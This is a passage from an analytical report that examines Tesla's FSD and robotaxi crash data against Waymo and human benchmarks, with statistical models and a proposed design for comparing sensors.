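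The third objection concerns drivers who take over just before a crash. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The shorter limit could leave out a crash that began with a bad manoeuvre by FSD, but the longer one will include some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD. Publishing the count under both limits would show how much the choice of limit changes the total.

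Tesla collects its data over a mobile connection. The company acknowledges in its safety report that poor coverage or damage to the car's communication system can prevent an event from being recorded. The worst crashes are the most likely to damage that system, so the missing crashes may be more severe than the recorded ones.

Tesla's count of airbag crashes probably leaves out most collisions with pedestrians. A 2,000 kg car that hits a 70 kg person at 50 km/h slows by less than 2 km/h, which is usually far too little to set off an airbag.

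Outsiders can't easily correct the figures, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. The senators want NHTSA to require both, along with road type and operating conditions. NHTSA says, fairly, that it created the crash reporting system to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies. But no other national source exists, and IIHS also concluded that the current system cannot monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

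Tesla has responded only partially. It had already revised its method before Musk showed the 85 percent chart, and it says it redacts crash reports to protect confidential business information. Descriptions of its robotaxi crashes became public in May 2026, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, but many reports on its supervised cars remain redacted. These include reports on three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reported as engaged. Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified those crashes in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

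Even perfect crash figures would measure the combined performance of the driver and the system. In studies of BMW and Nissan cars, IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This finding is a reason to ask for a comparison of similar drivers in similar Teslas, with and without FSD, on the same roads. It does not refute Tesla's claim, because the systems studied are older and less capable than FSD.

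### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla's taxis in Austin began with a human safety monitor aboard, and the company started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Three accounts combine the crashes reported to NHTSA with Tesla's mileage. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) and *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* (Dagens) cover the period with monitors. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from an analyst's newsletter, covers the driverless cars.

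| Period | Monitor aboard | Reported crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2025 | Yes | 9 | About 500,000 | About 55,000 |
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Yes | 14 | About 800,000 | About 57,000 |
| Late January to September 2026 | No | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 83,000 |

The data do not establish that the taxis are more dangerous than human drivers, although all three headlines state or imply it. Companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. Jacobs also gives the human rate as one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, but that roughly counts crashes, not crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles, the human rate is one per 300,000 miles. If the institute's 22 percent applied to Tesla, about five of the 24 driverless crashes would count as police-reportable, or one per 400,000 miles. With five events, Tesla's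 true rate could be anywhere from one per 170,000 miles to one per 1.2 million. The 22 percent also comes from other companies' crashes, under reporting rules that NHTSA has since relaxed.

Most of Tesla's crashes happened at low speed. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* gives a median speed before impact of 1 mph across all 43 robotaxi reports. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives the highest speed as 29 mph. Motorhead found five crashes, three of them since January, that are not evidence of how the software drives because a remote operator was steering the taxi.

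None of these accounts describes a collision with a pedestrian. Jacobs mentions one involving a cyclist, and Engadget reports that a taxi hit a dog that had run into the street, though the dog survived. Tesla's 2 million driverless miles are too few to show how safe its taxis are around pedestrians. At Waymo's benchmark rate of about one pedestrian injury crash per 2.9 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance.

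The same applies to Tesla's own statements. In July its AI chief reported "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). In October the company reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over 3.11 million miles, so the claim, if correct, is some evidence that Tesla's taxis rarely hurt anyone at the speeds they drive. But human drivers would have had only about one injury crash involving a pedestrian over that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none.

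The claim may also be wrong. Motorhead counts one driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla's figure leaves out cars with safety monitors aboard, so Tesla and Motorhead might classify that crash differently. Counts can also change later. Dagens reports that Tesla first described a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then added an injury in December.

Better evidence could come soon. A fleet must drive a little under 9 million miles without injuring a pedestrian to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it injures pedestrians less often than the benchmark. Tesla had passed 10 million driverless miles by December 2026, and the crash reports for most of those miles had not yet appeared.

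### Ordinary cars with and without radar

Cars with automatic emergency braking far outnumber self-driving cars, so their crash records should be more informative. Using data from crashes on real roads, IIHS found that the feature reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent. That figure is for the feature as a whole and does not separate systems with one camera from those with two or with radar.

Tesla's removal of radar in May 2021 created a natural experiment. Model 3 and Model Y cars built for North America that April had radar, and those built in June did not. The cars were otherwise nearly the same, so an insurer could compare how often each group injured pedestrians. Suppose the group with radar injures one pedestrian per 20 million miles, and the rate without radar is 20 percent higher or lower. Even with 100,000 cars in each group, each driving 10,000 miles a year, the radar group would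 have only about 50 such crashes a year. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 350 crashes in that group, or seven years.

The experiment did not run that long, because Tesla switched off the radar in the older cars and both groups then drove on cameras alone. The older cars can be compared before and after that change, but the same updates altered the rest of the software, so none of these records isolates the sensor's effect.

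### Why the fleets cannot simply be compared

Radar and LiDAR may not account for all of the difference between Waymo's crash record and Tesla's, because the two also differ in the other ways listed in the table.

| | Waymo taxis | Tesla driverless taxis | Teslas using FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar, LiDAR | Cameras | Cameras |
| Human help | Remote staff advise the car | Remote staff sometimes drive | A driver supervises |
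| Roads | Mapped cities; figures cover surface streets | Limited areas, mostly at low speed | 58% of miles on highways |
| Main safety figure | Crashes with any injury | Injuries | Crashes with an airbag |

Driverless fleets and human drivers also operate at different hours and in different weather. Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin do not run late at night, when human crash rates are highest. A fleet that stays parked in fog will have no crashes in fog, whatever its sensors can detect. The nine low-visibility crashes that NHTSA is examining have the opposite weakness, because they leave out the low-visibility drives that FSD completed without crashing.

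A simple model shows how far such differences can mislead. The number of pedestrians a fleet injures per mile is

r = e · p · q

where e is the number of people per mile for whom the car must brake, p is the share it misses, and q is the chance that a miss leads to an injury. Fleet A drives slowly on quiet streets. It meets 20 such people per 1,000 miles, misses one in 100,000 and injures half of those it misses. Fleet B drives faster in a busy city centre. It meets 100 people per 1,000 miles, misses one in a million and injures all of those it misses. Both fleets injure one pedestrian per 10 million miles, although A's detector is ten times worse.

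Adjusting the crash data for roads and speed, as Waymo does for location, would help. But no adjustment can separate the effects of Waymo's sensors from those of its software, maps and cautious driving, because all of them were present on every driverless mile.

### Comparing sensors on the same encounters

To isolate the effect of the sensors, researchers would have to hold everything else fixed. They could take recordings from cars that carry cameras, radar and LiDAR, and replay them through four versions of one system: one with all the data, one without LiDAR, one without radar and one with cameras alone. The pedestrians, lighting and car speed would be the same for every version.

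For the result to be meaningful, the researchers must train each version separately, with equal effort, and set all versions to the same rate of unnecessary braking. Otherwise, one version could score better simply by braking more readily. They also cannot use the LiDAR alone to determine who was present, since that would leave out people whom only the cameras recorded. Human annotators with access to all the sensors, and to later images in which the person is closer, would provide a better reference.

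The researchers should count misses per encounter, not per image. Only encounters on which the two versions disagree help determine which is better. Suppose that in 100,000 encounters the camera-only version misses 30 people and the full version misses 10, with eight people missed by both. The full version caught 22 people whom the camera-only version missed, and missed two whom it caught. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 28,000 such tests. Showing a difference of that size from crash records would take many millions of miles of driving.

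Replaying a recorded drive cannot show how a camera-only car would have driven, and such a car might have slowed down earlier in the fog. The test therefore measures how far away each version recognises people, not how many it would hit. Researchers would need closed-loop simulation or track tests to find out whether slowing down makes up for the difference in recognition distance. The result would also apply only to the cameras and software tested. Tesla's cameras differ from Waymo's, so Tesla would have to fit radar and LiDAR to some of its own cars and record encounters with them.
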